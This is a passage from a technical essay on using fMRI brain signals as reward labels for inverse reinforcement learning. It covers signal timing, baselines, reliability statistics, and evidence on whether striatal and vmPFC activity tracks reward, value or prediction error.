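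y₅ = r₁ + 0.57r₂

y₇ = 0.73r₁ + r₂

If the driver enjoys overtaking and is indifferent to the light, the rewards might be (1, 0), and y₅ is 1. If the rewards are (0.43, 1), y₅ is also 1. We can't distinguish these two drivers from the reading at 5 seconds, but we can from the reading at 7 seconds, which is 0.73 for the first and about 1.31 for the second. This difference of 0.58 is obvious if the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.1, but not if the standard deviation is 0.6.

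Solving the two equations gives r₁ = (y₅ − 0.57y₇)/0.58 and r₂ = (y₇ − 0.73y₅)/0.58. This is the simplest case of deconvolution, the unmixing of overlapping responses. Subtracting one noisy reading from another and dividing by 0.58 roughly doubles the noise. If the events are one second apart, the same method multiplies the noise by about seven. Fitting the whole curve instead of two readings gives better estimates, but they are still about 1.7 times as noisy as estimates for isolated events when the events are two seconds apart, and about three times as noisy when they are one second apart.

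Deconvolution also requires the right h(t), and the true response varies between regions and between people. Suppose the driver's rewards are (1, 0) and the response peaks at 6 seconds, but the researcher assumes 5. The readings are then 0.89 and 0.92, and the equations give rewards of about 0.63 and 0.46. The one-second error assigns almost half a unit of reward to a traffic light that the driver did not care about, and averaging more scans will not correct it.

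The alternative is to space the events out.

| Time between events | Events per hour | First response remaining at the peak of the second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1,800 | 73% |
| 4 seconds | 900 | 35% |
| 8 seconds | 450 | 4% |
| 12 seconds | 300 | 0.3% |

When situations are presented 12 seconds apart, the overlap between responses is negligible in this model, although real responses often dip below the baseline for some time afterwards. An hour of scanning then gives 300 readings, or 30 reward labels if each situation needs ten repetitions to average out the noise. Scanning the same person for a hundred hours would give 3,000 labels.

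As Logothetis describes, many early studies kept people in one condition for 20 to 60 seconds and compared the average signal with that of another condition. These block designs give a strong signal, but each block yields only one number, which also depends on how alert the person is. Event-related designs track the response to individual events. Experimenters often vary the gaps between events at random so that the responses overlap by different amounts, which allows a regression to separate them.

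People outside the laboratory don't behave in this way. The woman at the bakery always queues before she eats. If the gap is also short and fairly constant, the two responses always overlap in the same way, so a regression has little information to separate them. An experimenter could sometimes send her away without a pastry, but that would change the situation being studied. Rapid changes are particularly hard to measure. If good and bad moments, worth +1 and −1, alternate every two seconds, their responses almost cancel, leaving a ripple of only about 0.14 on either side of the baseline. A steady series of good moments at the same pace would raise the signal to about 2.8. A driver's small steering corrections, and any satisfaction or alarm that goes with them, change at about the speed that fMRI is worst at following.

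### Units, baselines and drift

Raw fMRI values have no natural unit. They depend on the machine, its settings and the position of the head, so researchers usually convert them into percentage changes from a baseline. This removes some differences between scanners, but a percentage change in the BOLD signal does not equal the percentage change in neural activity, because it also depends on blood volume, how strongly the vessels react and how much oxygen the tissue was extracting beforehand. These factors vary between regions and between people.

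Logothetis concluded that the size of the signal cannot accurately reflect differences between brain regions, or even between tasks in the same region. A better estimate of oxygen use would not solve this, because the response also depends on how many neurons take part. A few neurons firing much faster may matter more to a decision than a large population firing slightly faster, yet produce a smaller signal. If a pastry raises the signal by 0.4 percent and a chat with a friend raises it by 0.2 percent, we cannot conclude that the pastry is more rewarding, let alone twice as rewarding.

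Blood chemistry can change the scale too. *Hypercapnia dissociates neuronal and hemodynamic responses impairing neurovascular coupling* reports that when mice breathed air with 5 percent carbon dioxide, their BOLD response to a sensory stimulus was suppressed while neuronal activity stayed the same. People in reward experiments normally breathe ordinary air, but they may breathe differently when they are excited or anxious, and a reward signal that changed scale with excitement would be misleading in the situations that matter most.

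Like its unit, the zero point of the fMRI signal is arbitrary. Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack (2024), in *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates*, examined the monetary incentive delay task, a standard way to study reward in a scanner. A cue tells the person how much money is at stake, and after a short wait the person has to press a button quickly enough to win. To measure anticipation, a researcher can subtract either the response to a neutral cue, where no money is at stake, or an implicit baseline, which consists of whatever parts of the task the statistical model leaves out.

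With the implicit baseline, the sign of the result can depend on the model, because the baseline includes whatever the model leaves out. A model that covers only the cue leaves the wait in the baseline, and vice versa. Demidenko and colleagues found that these two models gave nearly opposite maps from the same scans. Activity in visual and motor areas and the insula was below the baseline in one map and mostly above it in the other. A reward function needs a meaningful zero, as the theorems showed, but here the zero depended on the analyst's choice of model.

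The baseline also drifts slowly over an hour as the scanner warms up, the head shifts slightly and the person grows tired. Epp and colleagues found the signal stable over three-minute blocks in a control experiment with 18 people, so drift matters mainly over longer periods. Researchers usually filter out changes slower than about two minutes. This removes the scanner's drift, but also any signal that the person is gradually enjoying the session less. Because of this filter and the blur, fMRI is mostly limited to changes that take between several seconds and a couple of minutes. Comparisons are safest between options that the person sees close together in time and in random order.

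A researcher can still rescale each person's signal, for instance by treating the response to winning twenty dollars as one unit. This would put two people on a common scale only if twenty dollars were worth the same to both and the scale found with money also applied to other things.

### How well the measurements repeat

Researchers usually measure repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). They scan a group of people twice and calculate, roughly,

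ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

An ICC of 1 means that each person's reading differs from the group average by the same amount both times. By a common convention, values below 0.4 are poor, 0.4 to 0.59 fair, 0.6 to 0.74 good and 0.75 or more excellent. The ICC is sensitive to changes of scale. In an example from Demidenko and colleagues, five people have readings of 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 on the first occasion and three times as much on the second. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.6.

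In *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020) combined 90 experiments with 1,008 participants and found an average ICC of 0.397, just inside the poor range. They concluded that common task-fMRI measures were not yet suitable for studying differences between individuals. According to a summary of their results in *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation*, the kind of task, its length and the time between scans made no significant difference. In a later exchange with critics, Elliott and colleagues agreed that no single figure can describe every measure researchers might extract from a scan.

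The results for the incentive delay task are worse. Demidenko and colleagues analysed each of three groups (60, 81 and 119 people) in 240 ways, varying how much they smoothed the images, how they corrected for head movement, which part of the task they modelled and which conditions they compared. Between two runs in the same session, the median ICC was 0.11 in the youngest group and 0.18 in the other two. The best analysis for each group reached an ICC between 0.43 and 0.55. The average ICC was in the poor range in the nucleus accumbens, the region many researchers would choose as a source of reward labels. More thorough correction for head movement slightly lowered the ICC.

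*Striatal Response to Reward Anticipation as a Biomarker for Schizophrenia* found more encouraging results on the same task, with moderate reliability in the ventral striatum of healthy people over about 90 days, though poor reliability in patients with schizophrenia. Sample size may explain some of the disagreement. When Demidenko and colleagues drew groups of different sizes from a larger dataset, the estimated reliability varied most in groups of fewer than about 275 people. Most studies of reliability are far smaller.

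A low ICC is less damaging to reward inference than it looks, because the ICC measures how reliably scans distinguish one person from another. If a cue for five dollars raised everyone's signal by the same amount, the variance between people would be zero, and so would the ICC, even if the scanner distinguished five dollars from nothing every time. To learn what one woman wants, a researcher needs her readings for a pastry and for a chat to differ in the same way whenever she is scanned. The group results suggest that there is a real effect to find, since a group's average maps from different runs had rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.84 in the data of Demidenko and colleagues.

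Similarity between people is only part of the explanation. For one baseline version of the analysis, Demidenko and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.27 between people and 0.91 between runs within the same people. Averaging across a group removes much of the variation within people, but also whatever is particular to each person's preferences, which IRL is meant to recover.

Behaviour can be much more repeatable than the fMRI signal. In *The YOUth cohort study*, adults performed a task that tested how well they could hold back a response. Their behaviour had an average ICC of 0.85, while the two brain measures from the same task had 0.44 and 0.52. If a person's brain signal and choices imply different preferences, this gap in repeatability is a reason to suspect the brain signal first. It is a limited reason, because repeatable data can still be uninformative. The man who eats cake from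 habit, for example, chooses it every time whether or not he likes it.

### Different analyses of the same scans

Different teams can reach different conclusions from the same scans. In a 2020 study, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same data. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes the data as scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to a particular feature of the task. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and their answers varied considerably.

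Some of this variation came from the form of the questions. Two teams could produce similar brain maps and still give opposite answers because one result fell just above the significance threshold and the other just below it. A reward decoder uses the continuous readings and doesn't need such a threshold, so the outputs of its possible versions may differ less, though they would still differ. Smoothing affects how much of a neighbouring region's activity enters the ventral striatum's reading, and the choice of baseline can change the reading's sign. A laboratory that fixed one method in advance would get consistent labels, but another laboratory with an equally reasonable method might train a robot to behave differently.

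*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis* responds by treating all the analyses as valid and combining their results. This makes the outcome depend less on any one team's preferences, but it would not remove an error that all the teams share, such as assuming the same wrong shape for the haemodynamic response. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) published *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, a dataset for tracing where the differences between analyses come from. It contains the results of 24 typical analyses for each of 1,080 people making simple movements. A comparable dataset for valuation would be more useful here, because rewards, unlike movements, have no obvious right answer.

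### Longer scans and better measures

The most direct remedy for random error is to scan each person more. If one scan has reliability R and the errors in different scans are independent, the average of n scans has reliability

Rₙ = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

Five scans would raise the reliability of 0.397 reported by Elliott and colleagues to 0.77, which counts as excellent. From the median of 0.18 in the incentive delay task, reaching the excellent range would take 14 scans. That is expensive but possible for a small number of people, and a reward model for one person requires scanning only that person. *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* scans the same individuals repeatedly on the incentive delay task and on a task with shared rewards. It tests how reliability depends on the number of trials, from eight upward, and compares the ventral striatum alone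 with a pattern spread over many voxels. Demidenko and colleagues note that such patterns are often more repeatable than single voxels.

Stronger magnets reduce the spatial blur by allowing voxels less than a millimetre across. A 0.8-millimetre voxel contains about 26,000 cortical neurons, compared with 400,000 in a 2-millimetre voxel. Voxels this small can begin to separate columns of similar neurons, which are 0.2 to 0.5 millimetres wide. But the blood responds no faster in a stronger magnet, and smaller voxels give noisier readings.

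Averaging repeated measurements helps only if the quantity being measured stays the same. Responses in the incentive delay task tend to weaken from earlier runs to later ones. Demidenko and colleagues suggest this as one reason why two runs on the same day agreed less well than sessions more than a year apart. The weakening may be a property of the signal, or the person may care less about the money in later runs. In the second case, the scanner is measuring a real change in reward, and the average across runs does not quite match the reward in any of them.

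## Imaging studies with learning models: reward, value or prediction error

Even a noiseless, repeatable BOLD signal would be the wrong training signal for a reward model if it tracked value instead of reward. Neuroscientists mostly use model-based fMRI to find out whether a brain region tracks reward, value or prediction error. This method compares the BOLD signal in each region with the quantities that a learning model computes.

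### Matching a learning model to a scan

A person in the scanner makes a series of choices, for example between slot machines that pay small sums. In the simplest learning model, the person expects a payment V, receives a payment r, and then changes the expectation by α(r − V), where r − V is the prediction error and α is the learning rate. The researcher fits the model by finding the learning rate that makes the recorded choices most probable. The fitted model then gives an expectation and an error for every trial. Suppose a machine pays either 40 cents or nothing, the person first expects 20 cents, and α is 0.5. If the machine pays 40 cents, the error is 20 cents and the expectation rises to 30 cents.

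| Trial | Expected value (cents) | Reward (cents) | Prediction error (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| 3 | 15 | 40 | +25 |

The researcher spreads each column out in time to allow for the haemodynamic response, then looks for voxels whose signal rises and falls with that column. The approach is still widely used, according to *Computational parametric mapping of functional neuroimaging data* (2026).

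Model-based fMRI assumes the rewards that IRL has to infer. The researcher fills in the reward column by assuming that people want money and that 40 cents is worth twice as much as 20. The columns can also be very hard to tell apart. In this short example, reward and prediction error have a correlation of 0.997, so a voxel whose activity tracked one would appear to track the other.

### What 206 experiments found

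Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, pooled 206 fMRI experiments with 3,857 participants. They collected the brain coordinates where each experiment reported a signal that changed with subjective value (how much people preferred one outcome or option to another) and looked for places where these coordinates clustered more than chance would predict. Of the 200 experiments that found activity rising with value, 72.5 percent found it in the striatum and 56 percent in the vmPFC. Of the 77 that found activity rising as value fell, 28.6 percent found it in the striatum and 15.6 percent in the vmPFC.

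These percentages count reports and don't measure how strong the responses were. The reported locations also varied, and it was rare for more than half the experiments in any comparison to agree to within a centimetre.

The evidence that activity follows value was strongest for the vmPFC and the front of the ventral striatum. Activity there rose with value both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, for money as well as for rewards such as juice or music. Other regions, including the anterior insula and much of the rest of the striatum, responded to both large gains and large losses. Eleven of the experiments found activity that rose as people waited for a worse outcome, and nine of those placed it at the same spot in the right striatum. A robot that used this signal as its reward would treat the prospect of a heavy fine as good.

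Even for the vmPFC, the evidence about losses is limited. Only ten experiments found any region that responded more to a small loss than to a large one. Bartra and colleagues concede that the vmPFC signal might rise with gains and stay flat for losses, in which case a decoder would assign the same value to losing one dollar and losing a hundred.

What the signal means also depends on timing. A vmPFC response appeared in 22 of 27 experiments on the moment of decision, compared with 72 of 140 on the moment of outcome. During a decision, the signal can only reflect a prediction, which is closer to value. When the outcome arrives, it may reflect the reward, or the difference between the reward and the prediction. The meta-analysis could not separate these two because most of the original experiments gave no measure of what people had expected.

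### Separating value from prediction error

One experiment did measure expectations, in sixteen hungry volunteers at the California Institute of Technology. Before the scan, they bid for 50 snacks in an auction whose rules made it best to bid what each snack was worth to them. In the scanner, they accepted or refused 300 offers, each combining a snack, a price and a random gain or loss of money that applied whether or not they accepted. Some prices were negative, meaning that the volunteer would be paid to take the snack.

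Suppose someone values a chocolate bar at $2, its price is $1, and the offer comes with a $2 prize. The net value of buying the bar is $1, and the whole trial is worth $3. If earlier trials have led the person to expect $1, the prediction error is $2. With snacks alone, the snack's value and the prediction error would have had a correlation of 0.78. Adding prices and prizes reduced it to 0.31.

Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the vmPFC, tracked the value of the snack. Activity in a neighbouring part of the orbitofrontal cortex tracked the net value, and activity in the ventral striatum tracked the prediction error. The ventral striatum responded to the price and the prize but not to how much the person wanted the snack. This may explain why earlier experiments found that the striatum responded to people's preferences among products. When products appear one after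 another, a product that someone likes is better than the average of those before it, so it produces a positive prediction error.

The separation was less complete than this map implies. The effect of prediction error was not significant in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, but it was also not significantly smaller there than in the ventral striatum. With 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest signal.

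*Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* tests conditions that every prediction error signal must meet, so it doesn't need to choose a learning rate. Suppose people play lotteries with known odds. Within one lottery, a better prize must produce a higher signal. For a given prize, a better lottery must produce a lower signal, because the player expected more. All prizes that were certain beforehand must produce the same signal, because none of them is a surprise. A pure reward signal would fail the last condition, since it would be higher for a certain gain of five dollars than for a certain loss of five.

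Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex met the conditions. This is good evidence that activity in the striatum reflects prediction error, and the snack experiment supports the same conclusion. For the medial prefrontal cortex the two results are in tension, because the snack experiment found activity reflecting value nearby. Noise also makes the condition about guaranteed prizes easier to meet, because researchers have to check that there is no difference, and noise can hide one.

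Fischer, Bourgeois-Gironde and Ullsperger (2017), in *Short-term reward experience biases inference despite dissociable neural correlates*, used a task in which immediate reward could conflict with long-term value. Twenty-four people drew from urns that were either good or bad in the long run. In some rounds, a win of 40 points had a probability of 10 percent from a good urn and 25 percent from a bad one. Someone who had thought the two urns equally likely should respond to this win by lowering the probability of a good urn to 29 percent (0.10/0.35). Activity in the ventral striatum and vmPFC correlated with the prediction error for the points, while activity in the dorsal striatum and the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, correlated with how much the person should have changed their beliefs. A decoder trained on the ventral striatum would therefore have registered the win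 as positive, even though it was evidence of a bad urn. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure reward rather than value. But prediction errors in this task mostly reflected the points themselves, so the study gives little help in deciding whether the ventral striatum followed the points or the prediction error.

### What happens when an agent receives the wrong quantity

An invented example shows why it matters whether a signal measures reward or value. A person at a shop door can eat or wait. Eating gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while waiting gives a reward of 0 and leaves both options open. The discount factor is 0.9. Being at the door has a value of 10, because the person can eat at once. Waiting one step and then eating has a value of 9, so the person eats.

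Suppose a researcher decodes a person's value perfectly from a brain scan and gives an agent that number as its reward at every step. If the agent eats, it receives 10 and the episode ends. If it keeps waiting, it receives 10 at every step, which with a discount factor of 0.9 totals 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, so it waits forever.

Using the prediction error as the agent's reward gives a better result. Eating produces an error of 10 − 10 = 0, because the person expected it. Waiting produces 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 at every step, for a discounted total of −10, so the agent eats. This result follows from the shaping theorem, because the prediction error is the true reward shaped with value as the potential.

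| What the agent receives | Total for eating | Total for waiting forever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 0 | Eats |
| Decoded value | 10 | 100 | Waits |
| Prediction error | 0 | −10 | Eats |
| Prediction error plus 2 per step | 2 | 10 | Waits |
| Prediction error with negative readings lost | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |

The fourth row adds a constant of 2 to every reading, as an fMRI baseline might, since its zero is arbitrary. Waiting now gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent never eats. Any constant above 10/9 (about 1.1) has this effect. In the last row, the scanner detects positive errors but not negative ones, so the agent has no reason to prefer eating. This is a real possibility because a fall in the BOLD signal is hard to interpret.

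The shaping argument also requires the person's values to stay the same while the researcher collects the labels. Suppose the person is new to the shop and walks to the door from the street. On the first visit they expect nothing, so arriving produces an error of 0. By the tenth visit they expect the meal, so eating it produces an error of 0. If the researcher labels the arrival from the first visit and the meal from the tenth, the agent will get no reward for a trip that is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Taking all the labels from the first visit, or all from the tenth, would preserve the right choice. Because fMRI is noisy, researchers have to average over many repetitions, which makes this kind of mixture likely.

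Mistaking value or prediction error for reward is less of a problem when each item is judged separately, as when an annotator rates one language model answer at a time. No later reward depends on the answer, so its reward and value are the same. If the answers come in random order, the prediction error is roughly the value of the current answer minus the average value of recent ones, so all three quantities rank the answers in about the same way. They can rank a robot's actions differently when it acts over many steps, because each action can affect later rewards.

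### Salience, confidence, attention and the range on offer

A signal can also track something that tends to accompany value, such as salience, which is high for anything important, good or bad. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* describes an experiment in which 18 people anticipated rewards and punishments, so that value and salience could vary separately. Activity in the vmPFC changed significantly with value but not with salience. Activity in the ventral striatum changed significantly with both, and the two effects were about equally strong. This agrees with the mixture that Bartra and colleagues found in the striatum, and it makes the vmPFC the safer region to decode value from wherever losses are possible.

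Part of what looks like a response to value in the vmPFC could be a response to how easy the choice is. *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity* (Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack, 2017) compared the value network with the default mode network across 466 experiments and found considerable overlap in the central vmPFC. The default mode network is more active when a task is easy, and an attractive option often makes a decision easy. Confidence raises the same difficulty, because people tend to be surer of a choice when one option is much better than the other. Researchers can collect confidence ratings and include them in the regression, but if confidence and value rise together on almost every trial, the regression cannot separate their effects.

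Attention is harder to control for. People look more at what they are about to choose, so attention and value tend to rise together. Recording eye movements helps, but people can also attend to something without looking at it.

The signal may also depend on the other options on offer. Bartra and colleagues assumed that receiving nothing counts as zero, but they point to evidence that people judge outcomes against what they expected or against the alternatives. Suppose a brain region adapts fully, so that the worst item in a session always reads 0 and the best reads 1. A snack worth $2 would read 1 in a session where values ran from $0 to $2, and 0.2 in a session where they ran from $0 to $10. The ranking within each session would be correct, but a researcher who pooled the two sessions would conclude that the snack had lost most of its value. Including a few of the same items in every session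 would reveal the change of scale, but would take up some scanning time.

### One scale for different goods

A reward function must place pastries, money and an hour of free time on a single scale. *Representations of Value in the Brain*, a 2015 primer, explains why economists expect the brain to do the same. People whose choices are consistent behave as if they measured every option on one scale, so it seemed reasonable to look for that scale in the nervous system.

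Several experiments have found a brain region that could carry the reward signal. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a 2024 review, reports that Chib and colleagues found activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) that followed how much people would pay for snacks, trinkets and gambles with money. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* describes a test with four categories of goods. Activity in the vmPFC, ventral striatum and posterior parietal cortex followed people's preferences across all four, even when the researchers left out any one category. Differences between tasks might have obscured the results of older studies, so Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, restricted their meta-analysis to 24 experiments that used the same kind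 of auction, with 731 participants, and also identified the vmPFC.

Separate groups of neurons could respond to food and to money within the same voxel, as Bartra and colleagues acknowledge, so a shared location does not establish a common scale. Experiments in which people trade one good for another provide stronger evidence. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a 2023 review, activity in the rear part of the vmPFC follows the rate at which people exchange money for the sight of attractive faces. A common scale would predict this result, which two separate signals in the same place would not obviously produce.

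*Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* (Seak, Volkmann and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful test of this kind. The researchers offered 24 people bundles of two milkshakes, one fatty and one sugary. A person might like 5 millilitres of the sugary one alone as much as 3 millilitres of it with 2 of the fatty one. From 504 choices per person, the researchers identified five equally liked bundles at each of three levels of preference. In the scanner, activity in the striatum, the midbrain and part of the orbitofrontal cortex was similar for bundles at the same level, despite their different contents, but differed between levels. The signal therefore combined the amounts of the two milkshakes in the proportions that each person's choices implied.

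A reward function also needs the sizes of the steps between levels, and the experiment showed only that the signal changes in order from the lowest level to the highest. Suppose the three levels have rewards of 1, 2 and 9, and the brain signal reads 1, 2 and 3. An even gamble between the lowest and highest bundles is worth 5, much more than the middle bundle, but its value calculated from the signal is 2, the same as the middle bundle. Two milkshakes are also an easy case, and nobody has drawn the equivalent curves for goods as different as a pastry and a friendship.

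### Doubts about whether the brain computes value

People could choose consistently without computing values. They might learn directly which action to take in each situation, or follow a rule such as picking the sweeter snack. An observer could still assign values that fit their choices, and those values would correlate with activity in any region that processes sweetness, attention or the upcoming action. On this view, brain activity should correlate with value whether or not the brain uses value to choose.

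Experiments that interfere with the orbitofrontal cortex have not settled whether it carries a value signal. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports this result in rats and notes that single neurons in the region often do not encode value independently of other information. Other experiments suggest that orbitofrontal neurons do signal value. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* recounts that neurons responding to an odour respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of the juice the odour predicts. A neuron that encoded only the juice's identity should respond the same way however thirsty the animal was. According to *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, when monkeys choose between juices, some neurons track the value of each offer and others track the value of the chosen juice. Fluctuations in their activity correlate with variations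 in choice, and electrical stimulation can bias the decision. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes the results of lesions and inactivation as conflicting, and adds that several other regions also represent value and influence choice.

The stimulation results are strong evidence that the vmPFC contributes to some choices, but they do not establish that it represents the value of all options on one scale. For reward inference, this dispute matters most when researchers apply a decoder to new situations. If the vmPFC computes value, a decoder trained on snacks has a reasonable chance of working for holidays. If the region instead processes a mixture of features that happens to match value among snacks, the decoder may fail as soon as those features change. A researcher who only wants extra evidence about snacks does not need to resolve the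 dispute.

### How weakly a scan separates one model from another

Model-based fMRI can work even when the model is wrong. In *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, Wilson and Niv (2015) calculated how much the wrong learning rate weakens the results. The effect depends on ρ, the correlation between the series of numbers generated with the true learning rate and the series generated with the researcher's.

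Take the most extreme mistake. With a learning rate of 0, the person's expectation never changes, so the prediction error is the reward minus a constant. With a learning rate of 1, the person always expects the last reward again, so the prediction error is the current reward minus the previous one. If the rewards are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the second series has a standard deviation of √2σ and a covariance with the first of σ². Then

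ρ = σ² / (σ × √2σ) ≈ 0.71

Every smaller mistake gives a higher correlation. The test statistic for the fMRI result is approximately

t = ρ × CNR × √[(T − 2) / (1 + CNR²(1 − ρ²))]

where T is the number of trials and CNR, the contrast-to-noise ratio, compares the size of the signal with the noise. With 50 trials and a CNR of 1, the right learning rate gives t = 6.9 and the worst possible one gives t = 4.0. Both are highly significant. This is convenient for anyone who wants to know where in the brain learning takes place. But a prediction error with a learning rate of 0 is just the reward, so the same calculation means that a region carrying pure reward would pass comfortably as a region carrying prediction error.

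Wilson and Niv confirmed this with scans of 16 people who chose between options that paid fixed amounts and a risky one that paid 0 or 40 cents. In the nucleus accumbens, the best and worst learning rates usually differed by less than 2 units of log likelihood, which is a Bayes factor of less than about 7 from an entire scanning session.

Wilson and Niv's second dataset, from 16 people choosing between four options whose payments drifted over time, gave clearer results. The vmPFC signal had a CNR of 11, compared with 0.4 in the accumbens, and was best fit by a learning rate of about 0.36. Yet vmPFC activity matched prediction error when the model's learning rate was set low and value when it was set high. They recommend designing the task so that the candidate signals can be distinguished, and checking that a supposed prediction error signal rises with the reward and falls with the expected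 reward.

The researchers who collected the first dataset had already learned more from it than Wilson and Niv's analysis might suggest was possible. They compared the accumbens response to the risky option with the response to one that always paid 20 cents. Both options have the same average payment, so a simple learning model gives them equal values. The values read from the brain differed, and they varied with each person's willingness to take the risk. Experimenters can thus learn something about valuation from a scan when they design the task around a narrow question. This result concerns the planner as much as the reward, because a dislike of risk may come from learning more from bad surprises than from good ones.

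*Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI* (2021) argues that model fitting does matter in computational psychiatry, which uses learning models to study mental disorders. IRL is in a similar position because it needs the right numbers for a particular person, and knowing which brain region to look in helps little.

### Values that change as people choose

The snack experiments treat each person's bids or ratings as fixed, but these predict choices rather poorly. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from 30 people who first said how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks, and then made 210 choices between pairs of them in a scanner. They chose the snack they had offered more for only 64 percent of the time.

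Zylberberg and colleagues supposed that the values themselves were changing, whereas the usual explanation is noise. Their algorithm raises a snack's value by a fixed amount each time the person chooses it and lowers it by the same amount each time they reject it. The best-fitting amount averaged 18 cents. Each snack appeared seven times, so one chosen the first six times would have gained $1.08 by its last appearance, more than a third of the scale. The updated values predicted both the choices and how long people took to make them better than the original ratings did.

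The algorithm worked better on the choices in their true order than in reverse. If the ratings had been inaccurate and the choices had gradually revealed true, unchanging values, the order should have made no difference. People were also more likely to choose the same snack again when the same pair reappeared soon afterwards. The advantage of the true order appeared again in one further dataset but not in another, where people alternated between choosing the snack they liked more and the one they liked less.

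Activity in the vmPFC tracked the updated values even after controlling for the original ratings. The original ratings alone had no effect there that survived whole-brain correction. This supports the economists' view that apparently random choices can reflect real changes in what a person wants. It also means that a scan and a rating from half an hour earlier may give different values and both be correct.

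The brain signal appears to track the person's current preferences, which favours using it to collect reward labels. But the updated values came entirely from behaviour, and the scan confirmed them without adding information beyond the choices. If choosing changes what people want, a long measurement session records preferences that the session helped to create.

### Inverse reinforcement learning inside the scanner

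People perform something like IRL when they work out what others want. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (2017), 43 people watched two others play slot machines that paid out food. The observers knew which foods each player liked but never saw the prizes, so they had to infer from the players' choices which food each machine delivered. One player shared the observer's tastes and the other had the opposite ones. A model based on inferring the prizes fitted the observers' own later choices better than one based on imitating the player.

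While observers watched, activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lies above the vmPFC, tracked the value of each choice to the player, even when the player was choosing food that the observer disliked. A value signal in someone's brain therefore need not reflect that person's own value. Annotators who judge an answer on behalf of an imagined user may produce a mixture of their own value signals and those they attribute to the user, which a decoder would have to distinguish. The difference in location might help separate them.

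The closest existing test of fMRI against IRL is the simulated driving study by Lee and colleagues. Ten students at Seoul National University drove along a virtual motorway for four blocks of about nine minutes, instructed to go as fast as they could without crashing. A neural network used each person's driving to learn a reward function that could score any situation on the road. Lee and colleagues then averaged the inferred reward across the group, from 12 seconds before each overtaking manoeuvre to 12 seconds after it, and compared the resulting curve with the average BOLD signal.

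The two curves had a correlation of 0.49 in the nucleus accumbens and, elsewhere in the striatum, 0.49 in the putamen and 0.76 in the dorsal caudate. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare two smooth curves with about 20 scans along each. Overtaking also involves pressing buttons, watching other cars and concentrating, and activity related to any of these could rise and fall over the same period. The strongest match was in the dorsal striatum, where Bartra and colleagues found responses to losses as well as gains.

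The method did less well on crashes, which were a harder test. Activity in the striatum fell when people crashed, as Lee and colleagues had predicted, but the curve of inferred reward around a crash did not closely match the signal in reward regions. Such a mismatch would make the inferred reward function a poor guide for a self-driving car. It may have arisen because crashes were too rare for the network to learn their reward, or because the BOLD signal combined disappointment with alarm.

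The comparison also tested only reward against activity in the striatum. The same network could have supplied a value and a prediction error for every moment of the drive, and the snack experiments give good reason to think that one of these would fit striatal activity better than reward does. Lee and colleagues plan to scan up to 50 people. With that many drivers, they could test all three quantities against each driver's own scan, on stretches of road that the network had not used for learning.

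## Databases and pattern classifiers: how well activity identifies valuation

The driving study and the snack experiments relied on forward inference, but inferring reward from a scan is reverse inference. The reliability of that inference depends on how often the same activity occurs without reward, so assessing it requires experiments on memory, language, pain and other topics as well as reward.

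### Reverse inference as a probability

*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) describes an argument that appears in nearly every imaging paper, including Poldrack's own. A researcher finds that a task activates brain region Z, which other studies have found active when people used mental process X, and concludes that the task engages X. The conclusion would follow only if Z were never active without X.

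Two of Poldrack's examples concern reward. In one, players of an economic game could punish others who had betrayed them, and the researchers took dorsal striatum activity as a sign that punishing was rewarding. In the other, rats had more striatal activity when they suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". This second conclusion compares the sizes of two rewards, and a scan would have to support such comparisons to supply reward labels.

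An argument can be logically invalid and still provide evidence. Poldrack used Bayes' rule to work out how much:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X)P(X) / [P(Z | X)P(X) + P(Z | not X)P(not X)]

The two conditional probabilities came from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons between experimental conditions from 749 papers. Poldrack tested the common inference from activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, to language. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19.1 percent) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5 percent). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. If a task was initially judged equally likely to involve language or not, seeing the activity should raise the probability that it did to 0.69. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate and more than 10 is strong.

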